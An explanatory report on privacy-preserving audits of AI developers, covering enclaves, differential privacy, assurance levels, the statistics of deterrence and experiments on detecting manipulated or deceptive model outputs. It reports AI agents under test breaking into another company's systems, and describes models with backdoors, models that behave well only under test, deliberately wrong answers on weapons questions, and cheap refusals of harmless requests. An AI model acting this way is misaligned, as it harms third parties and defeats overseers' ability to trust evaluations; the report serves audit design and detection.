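# Privacy-preserving AI audits: secure enclaves, cryptographic attestation, differential privacy and their effect on developers' incentives

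## What an AI audit needs to see, and what developers withhold

In an AI audit, an outside party examines a company's AI systems, records or practices to find out whether the company's claims are true, or whether it follows the rules that apply to it. It most resembles a financial audit, in which accountants from another firm read a company's private books and publish an opinion on them. In a privacy-preserving audit, the outside party reaches an opinion without reading the private material. Special hardware, cryptography or statistical noise limits what the auditor receives to a result that both sides agreed to release.

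Privacy-preserving audits are needed because the most telling evidence about an AI company is often something that somebody has good reason to keep private. A company endangers its users and its own business by handing over everything, but the public has to take its word if it hands over nothing. How far audits keep AI companies honest depends on how much an auditor can learn without seeing everything.

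Four parties have a stake in an AI audit. The developer is the company whose AI system, records or practices are audited. The auditor is the outside party that tests the developer's claims or compliance, and can be a non-profit such as METR or Apollo Research, a commercial firm, or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. The regulator sets the rules and penalises breaches. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for private auditors under public supervision, because most governments struggle to hire the experts and keep up with the technology, while unsupervised private auditors could drift into superficial checks. The users are usually the only party with no say in the audit. The developer's records contain their conversations and clicks, so an auditor who studies how people use a system may read what they typed.

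An auditor may ask how a model behaves, how the developer trained it, or how the company runs itself. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an example of the first kind at the French video platform Dailymotion. In 2023, outside researchers wanted to know whether the platform's recommendation algorithm unduly promoted suggestive videos. They wrote their analysis on mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code before letting it run on the real records. The researchers found that the algorithm did not unduly promote such videos, and they did so without seeing the records.

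One question about training is whether the developer has built an undisclosed model. To check, the auditor compares the company's declared training runs with its hardware logs and looks for hours of computation that no declared run explains. One question about practices is whether the company followed its own release procedure. The auditor repeats some of the safety tests that the procedure requires, reads the records of the release decision and interviews staff about how it was made.

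Outside evaluators have mostly tested models' behaviour before release, through external interfaces, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a recent example. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No test of a finished model shortly before release could have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Brundage and colleagues describe a related problem, "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but doesn't examine an internal research model with wider permissions. The finding then misleads anyone who applies it to the whole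 company.

### Four things that somebody wants to protect

Bluemke, Collins and colleagues give two general reasons why sharing evidence is risky in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. The first is the copy problem, which is that whoever receives a copy controls it from then on. The second is the bundling problem, which is that the information a recipient needs usually comes with information they should not see. A driver who shows a licence to prove her age, for example, also reveals her height and eye colour. The same problem arises on a much larger scale when an auditor needs one number from a log.

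Developers have the clearest reasons to withhold raw data. Training data can include personal details about people who never dealt with the developer, as well as licensed text, images and code. If the data leak, those people face exposure, fraud or discrimination, and suppliers will find it hard to sell material that circulates freely. Privacy law may also bar the developer from sharing some datasets. Even the finished model can reveal information about its training data. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list tests that infer from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training set. Attackers could exploit leaks with the same tests that auditors use to look for them.

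Logs can expose users or the developer. User conversations can be very intimate; Bluemke and colleagues mention language models in therapy apps. Internal agent transcripts, step-by-step records of what AI agents did inside the company, mostly expose the developer, since they can show its code, research plans and security weaknesses. Investigators also need these transcripts when something goes wrong. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents calls for transcripts, staff interviews and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days in total on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*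 (2026).

Model internals are a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input) and its gradients (which show how its output would shift if the weights changed). A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the developer built around it, so the harm extends well beyond the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. Every auditor with access gives thieves another way in. Tlaie and Farrell sort the threats by skill and intent, from an evaluator who carelessly stores login details in an unsecured repository to a state-backed team that breaks into the evaluator's systems.

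Companies also worry that evaluators who work inside them could take proprietary knowledge to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The talks have covered having company staff watch over the evaluators and banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

Auditors also keep some of their tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them and raise the score without making the model safer. This harms the people who rely on the result, as well as the auditor, who may have spent years on questions that are now worthless. Some tests, such as detailed questions about biological weapons, are also dangerous in themselves. The UK institute and Anthropic have therefore tried out a set-up that hides the test questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor, though they used public stand-ins for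 both.

These are all real reasons for secrecy, but an outsider can rarely tell them from bad ones. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as vital intellectual property can be the same information that bears on a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Mother Jones reported that when OpenAI agreed in late 2026 to host Apollo Research for four months, it kept the right to choose which employees the assessors could speak to and to withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", a clause broad enough to cover embarrassing information as well as genuine secrets.

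Beers and Toner think that, with the technology now available, developers can no longer cite privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive grounds for refusing outside researchers. Their cases support a weaker claim. In every deployment they describe, the developer could still veto any question it disliked, and the trial with Anthropic used GPT-2, a 2019 model far smaller than current systems.

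### How deep the auditor can look

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor compute on the model's weights and internal activations. Grey-box access gives a partial view, such as the scores that the model assigns to each possible next word. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues.

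An auditor can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell distinguish a "de facto" form, in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but never holds its parameters. Most techniques for private audits of model internals aim at this form. White-box access covers only the model, so an auditor who can inspect every weight may still not know whether the company's managers ignored a warning before release.

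Contracts are one way to protect what the auditor sees. Companies routinely open their files to financial auditors and would-be buyers under non-disclosure agreements, sometimes in "clean rooms", isolated environments where a few cleared people can study documents. These arrangements already work and need no new technology. But a contract mostly punishes leaks after they happen, and the auditor becomes one more party who knows the secret and has to be trusted by others. Technical protection is meant to keep the auditor from learning the secret at all, and it comes in two forms that are easy to confuse.

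Suppose an auditor wants to know in how many conversations last month a chatbot encouraged self-harm. Input privacy means computing on information without any party seeing what the others supplied, so the auditor can get the count without reading any conversations. Output privacy means limiting what the released result reveals about the information behind it. Suppose the count drops from 412 to 411 when one user deletes her account. Anyone who sees both counts and knows she left can infer that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in one of her conversations, even though nobody read them.

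A secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter, provides input privacy. It does not limit what published results reveal about a single record, as when a count falls from 412 to 411. Differential privacy provides output privacy by guaranteeing, usually through added noise, that one record changes the probability of any result by at most a set factor. It does not stop whoever runs the computation from reading the conversations beforehand. An audit of sensitive logs may well need both.

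Remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code an enclave has loaded, provides integrity, not either kind of privacy. It lets outsiders check that the enclave loaded the analysis both sides approved and not a doctored version. Bluemke and colleagues separate such verification from privacy because it addresses the edit problem, in which whoever stores information can change it before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell. Privacy tools can make this problem worse, since an auditor who never sees the records is also poorly placed to notice tampering.

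In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) urged industry and academia to build security features into AI chips so that developers could back their claims with evidence. They highlighted one promising guarantee, that a model will never leave a particular chip, which outsiders could check through remote attestation.

### Assurance levels

The value of an auditor's conclusion depends on what the auditor could examine. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and each higher level adds to the access required by the one below.

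| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the company | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; reasoning text and output scores | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
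| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with the option to remove all safeguards | Safety documents, decision records, samples of training and testing logs, parts of the training data, interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models | Training data, detailed logs, computing records with cryptographic proof of origin, authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
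| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights and deployment settings | Tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware attestation, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | Evasion methods unknown to the designers; undiscovered flaws in cryptography |

The distinction between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most for deterrence. Up to AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes and sloppiness but assumes the company is not actively lying, whereas from AAL-3 the auditor also checks for lies. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 engagement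 costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has run audits at all four to count how many violations each one catches. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that would carry out such audits. The boundaries between levels are also imprecise. The paper calls model access at AAL-1 black-box but includes reasoning text and output scores, which its own glossary counts as grey-box.

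As the table shows, an AAL-1 auditor sees almost none of the developer's protected assets, whereas an AAL-3 auditor needs the training data, the logs and the weights. Even an honest developer therefore has the strongest reasons to refuse the audits that could expose a dishonest one. In September 2026, leading companies promised employee-like access, a commitment that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes. Even that access falls short of AAL-3 wherever the company may decide what to withhold.

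Brundage and colleagues propose that when a developer refuses a request without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. This remedy works only if developers with something to hide refuse more often than developers with nothing to hide. As long as both can cite users' privacy and the risk of theft, the auditor can learn little from a refusal about which kind of developer it is dealing with.

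## Separation: how well an audit tells compliance from violation

An auditor learns little from any audit result, including a refusal, if honest and dishonest developers produce it equally often. Suppose 90% of the developers that break a rule fail the audit, but so do 90% of those that keep it. A developer considering a violation then faces the same chance of a fine whether or not it breaks the rule, so the audit gives it no reason to comply.

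We can measure how well an audit tells compliance from violation by treating it as a statistical experiment. Chance affects the results because the auditor reads only a sample of the logs and a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. The results have probability distribution P if the developer complied and Q if it committed a violation. A decision rule determines which results lead to a fine. The detection rate, d, is the probability of a fine under Q, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the probability of a fine under P. Separation, s, is the largest value of d minus f that any decision rule can achieve.

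Take an invented audit with three possible results:

| Result | Probability if the developer complied (P) | Probability if it violated the rule (Q) | Q − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Minor finding | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Serious finding | 0.10 | 0.55 | +0.45 |

If the regulator fines developers only for serious findings, it fines 55% of violators (d = 0.55) and 10% of compliant developers (f = 0.10), a difference of 0.45. If it also fines them for minor findings, d rises to 0.75 but f rises to 0.40, and the difference falls to 0.35. The difference is largest when the regulator fines developers for exactly those results that are more likely under violation than under compliance, because adding any other result raises f at least as much as d.

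Separation is therefore the sum of the positive numbers in the last column. Each distribution adds up to 1, so the last column adds up to zero, and its positive and negative parts are the same size. This means that s is also half the sum of all the differences with their signs ignored:

s = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance between P and Q. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no result can occur under both.

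### How large the fine has to be

Now consider a risk-neutral developer, one that cares only about its expected gains and losses. Violating the rule saves it an amount c, and failing the audit costs it a fine F. If it complies, it still expects to pay fF because of false alarms. If it violates the rule, it expects to pay dF and keeps c. Compliance is at least as good for the developer when fF ≤ dF − c, which rearranges to:

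F × s ≥ c

The left-hand side is the audit's incentive value. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) derives the same condition for a single audit. It models networks in which independent operators supply storage, wireless coverage or computing power and post collateral that they lose if they fail an audit. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't model AI developers, but the arithmetic applies to them too.

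Separation matters because fines have a ceiling in practice. If the largest possible fine is F_max, the regulator can enforce compliance only if s is at least c / F_max. Without a ceiling, separation would hardly matter, because a big enough fine would make up for any separation above zero. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, makes a similar point about checking rarely. If the check is precise and high penalties are allowed, an arbitrarily low probability of checking is enough. Harris and Raviv (1979) go further and find no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, because a contract that makes the agent bear the financial results of its choices already gives it reason to take care. But a developer can't pay the full cost of a disaster if that cost exceeds everything it owns, and the law may not hold it liable for all of the harm.

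In an invented example, skipping a safeguard saves a developer $10 million and the law caps fines at $50 million, so separation must be at least 10/50, or 0.20. The regulator can choose either an audit that only queries the model through the interface customers use (its API) or the deeper audit whose results appear in the table above.

| | API-only audit | Deeper audit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate d | 0.30 | 0.55 |
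| False-alarm rate f | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Separation s | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Smallest fine that deters (c / s) | $66.7M | $22.2M |
| Possible under the $50M cap? | No | Yes |
| Compliant developer's expected fine at that level | $10.0M | $2.2M |

The API-only audit fails to deter the violation even with the largest legal fine. Violating the rule saves the developer $10 million and raises its expected fine by $7.5 million (0.15 × $50 million), for a net gain of $2.5 million.

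The last row shows a compliant developer's expected loss from false alarms, c × f / s, at the smallest fine that deters. If the law allowed the $66.7 million fine needed for deterrence under the API-only audit, this loss would be $10 million, as much as the safeguard costs. Under the deeper audit, it is $2.2 million. An honest developer therefore has a financial reason to prefer the deeper audit, though whether it would volunteer for one also depends on what it would have to reveal.

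### Auditing only some of the time

A regulator doesn't have to audit every developer. If it audits each one at random with probability p, separation falls from s to p × s. Qazi proves this assuming nobody knows beforehand whether an audit is coming. In the example, the deeper audit still deters at the maximum fine if the regulator runs it on about 44% of developers, because 0.44 × 0.45 is roughly 0.20. The API-only audit doesn't deter even if the regulator runs it on all of them.

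Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study how to choose these probabilities. In their model, people may lie about themselves to get a larger payment. For example, applicants might understate their assets to qualify for a US benefit that requires them to own less than $2,000 in countable assets. An agency checks some of the claims and penalises the lies it finds. Its checks never err, so d is 1, f is 0 and separation equals the probability of a check. To deter lying, that probability must be at least the gain from lying divided by the penalty, which is c / F again.

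Their results show that deterrence can fail abruptly. In one of their examples, half the population is entitled to a payment of 1 and the other half to a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. Everyone entitled to the lower payment lies if the agency checks less than a quarter of the higher claims, and nobody lies if it checks more. The scheme's value to the agency jumps from 0.25 to nearly 1.9 at that threshold, so an agency that falls slightly short loses most of the benefit. Deterrence also fails abruptly when the agency has a fixed budget. If the budget is below a certain size, it is an equilibrium for everyone to claim the top category, however the agency plans to allocate its checks.

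Das and colleagues also prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt the agency or overall welfare, because the agency can get the same deterrence from fewer checks. Adjusting the plan after seeing everyone's claims brings no further advantage, as long as penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments.

False alarms complicate the advice to audit less and fine more, and the paper leaves imperfect checks to future work. In the $10 million example, a compliant developer expects to lose $2.2 million whether the regulator audits everyone and fines $22.2 million or audits 44% and fines $50 million. But when everyone is audited, the developer has a 10% chance of a wrongful $22.2 million fine. When 44% are audited, it has a 4.4% chance of a wrongful $50 million fine, which a small company might not survive.

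### What privacy techniques can and cannot add

The feasible set of audits contains every audit the auditor can run within the privacy and security limits the parties insist on. If a new technique adds an audit to this set and removes none, the best achievable separation cannot fall, because the auditor can still run whichever audit was best before. It rises if the new audit separates better than all the old ones. If the developer in the example accepts only API queries, the best achievable separation is 0.15, too low for any legal fine to deter violations. If a secure enclave makes the developer willing to accept the deeper audit as well, it rises to 0.45.

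This reasoning depends on the old audits staying available. If a developer used to hand over its logs and now offers a noisy summary instead, the best achievable separation may well have gone down.

Filtering an audit result or adding noise to it cannot raise its separation, which is one form of the data-processing inequality. Suppose one auditor sees the original result and another sees only a filtered or noisy version. The first auditor can match the second by applying the same filter or adding the same kind of noise before deciding, so the first auditor's best rule separates compliance from violation at least as well as the second's.

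The three-result audit shows how much processing can reduce separation. If the developer lets the auditor report only whether there was any finding, minor and serious findings look the same and separation drops from 0.45 to 0.35. If the auditor instead reports a pass or a fail, and a random device reverses the verdict one time in ten, detection falls slightly to 0.54, false alarms rise to 0.18 and separation drops to 0.36. In general, reversing the verdict with probability r multiplies separation by 1 − 2r. Differential privacy calibrates its noise more carefully, and its privacy budget caps separation.

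Even so, an audit with separation of 0.36 needs a fine of only $27.8 million, well within the cap. Adding noise lowers separation by 0.09, but if the developer would accept the noisy version and refuse the clean one, the alternative is the API-only audit, with separation of 0.15. Privacy techniques raise separation only when they lead the developer to accept a more revealing audit than it otherwise would.

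The inequality does not apply when whoever filters knows the truth and filters accordingly. If guilty developers redact more than innocent ones, the redactions themselves carry information, as refusals can.

### Which extra information is worth having

Separation reduces an audit to one number, so two audits with the same separation can still differ in ways that matter. Blackwell (1951) developed a more demanding comparison in *Comparison of Experiments*. He treats an experiment as a list of probability distributions over results, one for each possible state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever the decision and however serious each error, a person who sees its result can match any set of expected losses attainable with the other.

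Blackwell relates this to a condition he calls sufficiency. One experiment is sufficient for another if someone who has the first's result can imitate the second's by adding randomness, without knowing the true state. He proves that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, and that the reverse also holds when there are two possible states. An audit has two states, compliance and violation. So if one audit is at least as good as another for every purpose, the weaker audit is equivalent to a noisy or filtered version of the stronger one. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the result accessibly.

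With two states, compliance and violation, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that the comparison depends only on errors of the first and second kind, which for an audit are false alarms and missed violations. One audit ranks above another if it detects at least as many violations at every false-alarm rate.

Many pairs of audits can't be ranked in this sense. For example, one audit might never accuse a compliant developer but catch only 45% of violators, while another catches every violator but also accuses 55% of compliant developers. Both have a separation of 0.45, so both deter the $10 million violation with a fine of $22.2 million. A compliant developer's expected fine is zero under the first audit and $12.2 million under the second. Separation therefore determines whether a capped fine can deter a violation, but not how much compliant developers pay for that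 deterrence.

Holmström studies when an extra piece of information is worth using in a contract. An owner cannot see how hard a worker tries and so pays by results. The worker is risk-averse and must be paid more to accept pay that depends partly on luck. Holmström concludes that a further signal is valuable, meaning that a contract using it can make both sides strictly better off, if and only if it is informative. A signal is uninformative if the results already contain everything it could reveal about effort. In symbols, with results x, signal y and effort a, the joint probability is then g(x, y) × h(x, a), where the factor containing the signal does not involve effort.

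One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the owner can find out which part failed, she can pay him more when it was one he didn't maintain. Logs can similarly show whether a skipped safeguard caused an AI incident.

Holmström's result holds for signals of any quality, as long as they cost nothing to obtain and use. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says that economists believe it to be the most robust principle in the field, and that it has influenced regulation as well as pay and insurance. The result still depends on its assumptions, one of which is that the worker has a single best level of effort under the contract. Holmström admits that this is very hard to verify except in specific problems.

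Holmström also warns that an informative signal may be worthless if the parties can use only certain kinds of contract. A capped pass-or-fail fine is one such contract. Suppose an auditor adds an independent test to the three-result audit, and violators do badly on it 55% of the time, compared with 50% for compliant developers. The test is informative but too weak to change the best verdict on any of the three results. A serious finding still indicates violation if the developer does well on the extra test, and a minor finding still indicates compliance if the developer does badly. Separation therefore stays at exactly 0.45. A developer could reasonably object to handing over more data for such a small gain in evidence.

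Holmström also observes that the owner can pay for the further signal only after a bad result, which saves money and still yields useful information. An auditor could likewise open user logs only after a worrying test of the model, so that most logs stay closed.

### Measuring separation against a developer that hides

These figures assume that the violator doesn't try to hide. A real one might recognise the auditor's test questions and switch the safeguard on only for those. It would then pass the API-only audit as often as a compliant developer does. Detection would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, the same as the false-alarm rate, so separation would be zero. A violator could also weaken a deeper audit by cleaning up its logs. If that lowered the detection rate from 0.55 to 0.28, separation would be 0.18, just under the 0.20 that deterrence requires.

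Qazi's definition of audit separation takes this into account. Separation is the gap between the probability that a compliant operator fails and the probability that a cheating operator fails after choosing its best available manipulation. This gap must be above zero for every profitable form of cheating and in every situation the operator might face. Qazi models the cheating operator as knowing the auditor's fixed rule and choosing, from all the distributions of evidence it could produce, the one least likely to fail. If both sides may randomise, the gap reduces to the total variation distance between the compliant distribution and the closest distribution a cheating operator could produce.

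If any profitable form of cheating has a gap of zero or less, a scheme based only on pass-or-fail verdicts cannot enforce compliance, whatever its rewards and penalties. The deterrent effect of a fine is its size multiplied by the gap. If the gap is negative, cheats fail less often than honest operators, and raising the fine makes cheating more attractive. Qazi notes that more detailed results or outside checks might expose cheating that a pass-or-fail verdict misses.

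Because a developer can choose how to cheat, the fine has to be large enough to deter every form of cheating. Qazi divides the gain from each form by its detection gap and calls the largest of these figures the deterrence ratio. The violation with the largest figure may not be the most profitable. In the running example, skipping the safeguard gains the developer $10 million and, with the deeper audit, needs a fine of $22.2 million. If falsifying a test report gained $3 million but had a detection gap of 0.05, deterring it would take a fine of $60 million, which is over the cap.

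A developer that can fool one API-only audit can probably fool a second in the same way, so running a weak audit twice probably helps less than it would if the audits' errors were independent. If they were independent and the regulator fined any developer that failed either audit, detection would be 0.51, false alarms about 0.28 and separation about 0.23, enough to deter under the cap. Qazi does not assume that auditors' errors are independent, because one faked measurement can reach every auditor at once.

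Losses other than the fine may also help deter violations. In Qazi's repeated game, an operator that fails an audit loses collateral and drops to a lower tier, where it earns less. Honest behaviour requires the immediate loss plus the discounted future loss to reach the deterrence ratio. Ignoring disguises, the API-only audit would deter violations at the $50 million cap if failing it also cost the developer $16.7 million in later business. Software imposes penalties automatically in Qazi's networks, whereas a regulator might decide not to impose them, or settle. Very large penalties can also backfire if some behaviour costs more than ordinary compliance but makes failure less likely. An AI company might, for instance, make its model refuse harmless requests as a precaution.

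Qazi expects the gap to depend heavily on how compliance is checked. The gap is close to its maximum when operators must prove cryptographically that they still store a file, and modest collateral is then enough. When auditors only sample the outputs of AI computations, the gap depends on how well they can tell a cheap substitute from honest work. As substitutes improve, the gap shrinks towards zero and the necessary penalty grows without limit.

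### Rules that no audit of this kind can enforce

Sometimes the rule itself makes it hard to tell compliance from violation. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which rules a regulator can enforce when it sees only an AI model's behaviour. In their setup, a company pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. The licence determines how much the company may earn based on its model's performance on test data. A good menu keeps out every non-compliant company, because none can expect to recover the fee, and gives every compliant company at least one licence it expects to profit from.

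They prove that such a menu exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions of evidence form a closed, convex set. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a company exactly on the threshold counts as non-compliant.

Convexity matters because the expected earnings from a mixture are the average of the expected earnings from its parts. If a licence makes the mixture profitable, it must make at least one of the parts profitable too. So if the rule forbids two models but permits a mixture of them, the regulator must either admit a company that violates the rule or exclude one that complies.

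Checklists can easily have this problem. Suppose a rule requires more than 80% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 70% for the first group and 95% for the second, and another model has the opposite scores. Both break the rule. A company that sends each query to one of the two at random scores 82.5% for both groups and complies, without having improved either model. Singh and colleagues describe two fixes, both with drawbacks. The regulator can forbid all such mixtures, which excludes some companies that meet the rule as written. Or it can set a threshold for a weighted average across groups, which is enforceable but, with equal weights, would accept either of the two models on its own.

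In a small simulation, a company mixed three forbidden distributions in equal parts. It got a licence from a regulator that tested the result against each of the three separately, but a regulator that tested against all their mixtures kept it out. Another experiment applied licences to image classifiers that had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using training photos in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. A model trained to rely less on the background reached the maximum licence value of 250, while an ordinary model, which often relied on the background, couldn't recover its entry fee of 15.

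The menu works like a statistical test that presumes the company non-compliant until the evidence suggests otherwise. It may wrongly clear a non-compliant company with a probability of at most the entry fee divided by the maximum earnings, which is 6% in the bird experiment. But the theorem covers only who enters the market, and any expected profit above zero is enough to bring a compliant company in. It leaves out the developer's savings from breaking the rule later, so a rule that passes this test still needs an audit with enough separation to outweigh them. It also assumes that the evidence comes from the service the company really sells, so it doesn't cover a model that behaves well only during tests.

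All of this holds for a regulator that sees only the model's behaviour. An auditor who could also see which model answered each query could check the two lopsided models separately and would find that both break the rule.

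## What an audit loses without data, logs or model internals

The company with two lopsided models is one of many whose violations a regulator cannot detect from outputs alone. When a violation leaves traces only in material that the developer withholds, violators and compliant developers produce identical results, so the auditor cannot tell them apart however many tests it runs. Which violations the auditor misses depends on whether the developer withholds model internals, training data or logs.

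### Model internals

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models worked mainly from inputs and outputs. Companies had defended this limit. While lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, and gave input/output testing as an example.

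A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones will cause failures. Finding no failures is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. The extreme case is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can give the same answers as one without it until the auditor happens on the trigger. White-box access lets the auditor search more systematically. Gradients show which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, and altering the activations directly can sometimes bring out failures that are hard to reach by changing the input.

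Black-box queries also test the model and its filters together. Suppose a developer claims to have removed a model's knowledge of chemical weapons but has only added a filter that blocks such answers. An auditor using the API gets a refusal either way. An auditor with white-box access can run the model without the filter, and can also fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples). If the knowledge returns after such brief training, the developer never removed it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

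Casper and colleagues survey techniques but don't measure how many more violations each one catches. They also concede that some of the most effective attacks on language models are prompts written by people, which require only black-box access. Cen and Alur take a milder position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), regarding black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaving open when an auditor needs more. Among its advantages, they list that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this guarantee fails if the developer recognises the auditor's queries and answers them differently.

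### How much each level of access adds

Two years later, Cen helped measure what happens when the developer does this. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied an auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's answer. The next level adds the raw score behind the answer (for a language model, a summary of the probabilities it gave to the words in its reply). Further levels add the activations of the hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.

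The researchers use a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They train it on cases where they know the truth and score it on new cases. A larger probe represents more computing power. They ran every combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times on each of three tasks.

In the fairness task, the probe estimates how much more often a model answers yes for one group of people than for another. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes, each making a yes-or-no decision from five numbers. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the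 answers alone.

In the manipulation task, the developer may answer an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to resemble the real one but get the opposite answer with similar confidence. The probe has to tell which responses are genuine. Goyal and colleagues score it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

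With only the model's answers, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. The first layer plausibly helps because it is closest to the input and still contains details that later layers have lost.

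If a higher score always means that manipulation is more likely, an AUROC of A implies a separation of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)) and at most 2A − 1. An AUROC of 0.50 therefore means zero separation, and 0.69 means a separation between 0.21 and 0.38 for a single response. An auditor who checks many responses can achieve greater separation.

Deeper access adds little when the auditor measures answers from the model that customers use, but much more when the developer may have swapped those answers for others. If the answers were swapped, a fairness audit estimates the wrong number, and extra queries only make that estimate more precise. Anyone who audits fairness from outputs alone therefore needs some other assurance that the answers come from the model that customers use.

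The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues tested a cruder form of cheating, in which the developer swaps in the nearest input that gets the opposite answer, however confident the model is about it. The model is usually unsure about such inputs, so its raw score is close to zero, and checking that score alone detected the cheating almost perfectly. A more careful developer might also fake the activations. The researchers expect this to be harder than changing an answer, but they didn't test it.

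The lie-detection task used four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

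| What the probe sees | Trained on 100 transcripts | Trained on 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

One hidden layer provides most of the benefit, and extra data doesn't fully replace it. With 3,000 transcripts, separation is at most 0.73 from the reply text and at least 0.80 once the probe has access to that layer. In this task, a developer could keep most of its model's internals secret without weakening the audit much, except with Mistral, where deeper layers added further benefit. The reply text was also more informative for some models than others. With a smaller probe, AUROC from the text alone ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. An access rule based on one model may therefore work poorly for another.

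The probe was much worse at detecting kinds of lie it hadn't been trained on. Average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which means separation is at most 0.34. In one test, models deliberately gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons when the user's request sounded harmful. Probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and adding hidden layers made detection somewhat worse.

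An auditor with more access can do worse in practice because they don't know which information to ignore, even though more access can't lower the best achievable separation. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe partly learned to detect the effect of the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. Better detection methods might extract more from the same access. The experiments didn't test access beyond activations, so they don't show what an auditor gains from weights, training data or logs.

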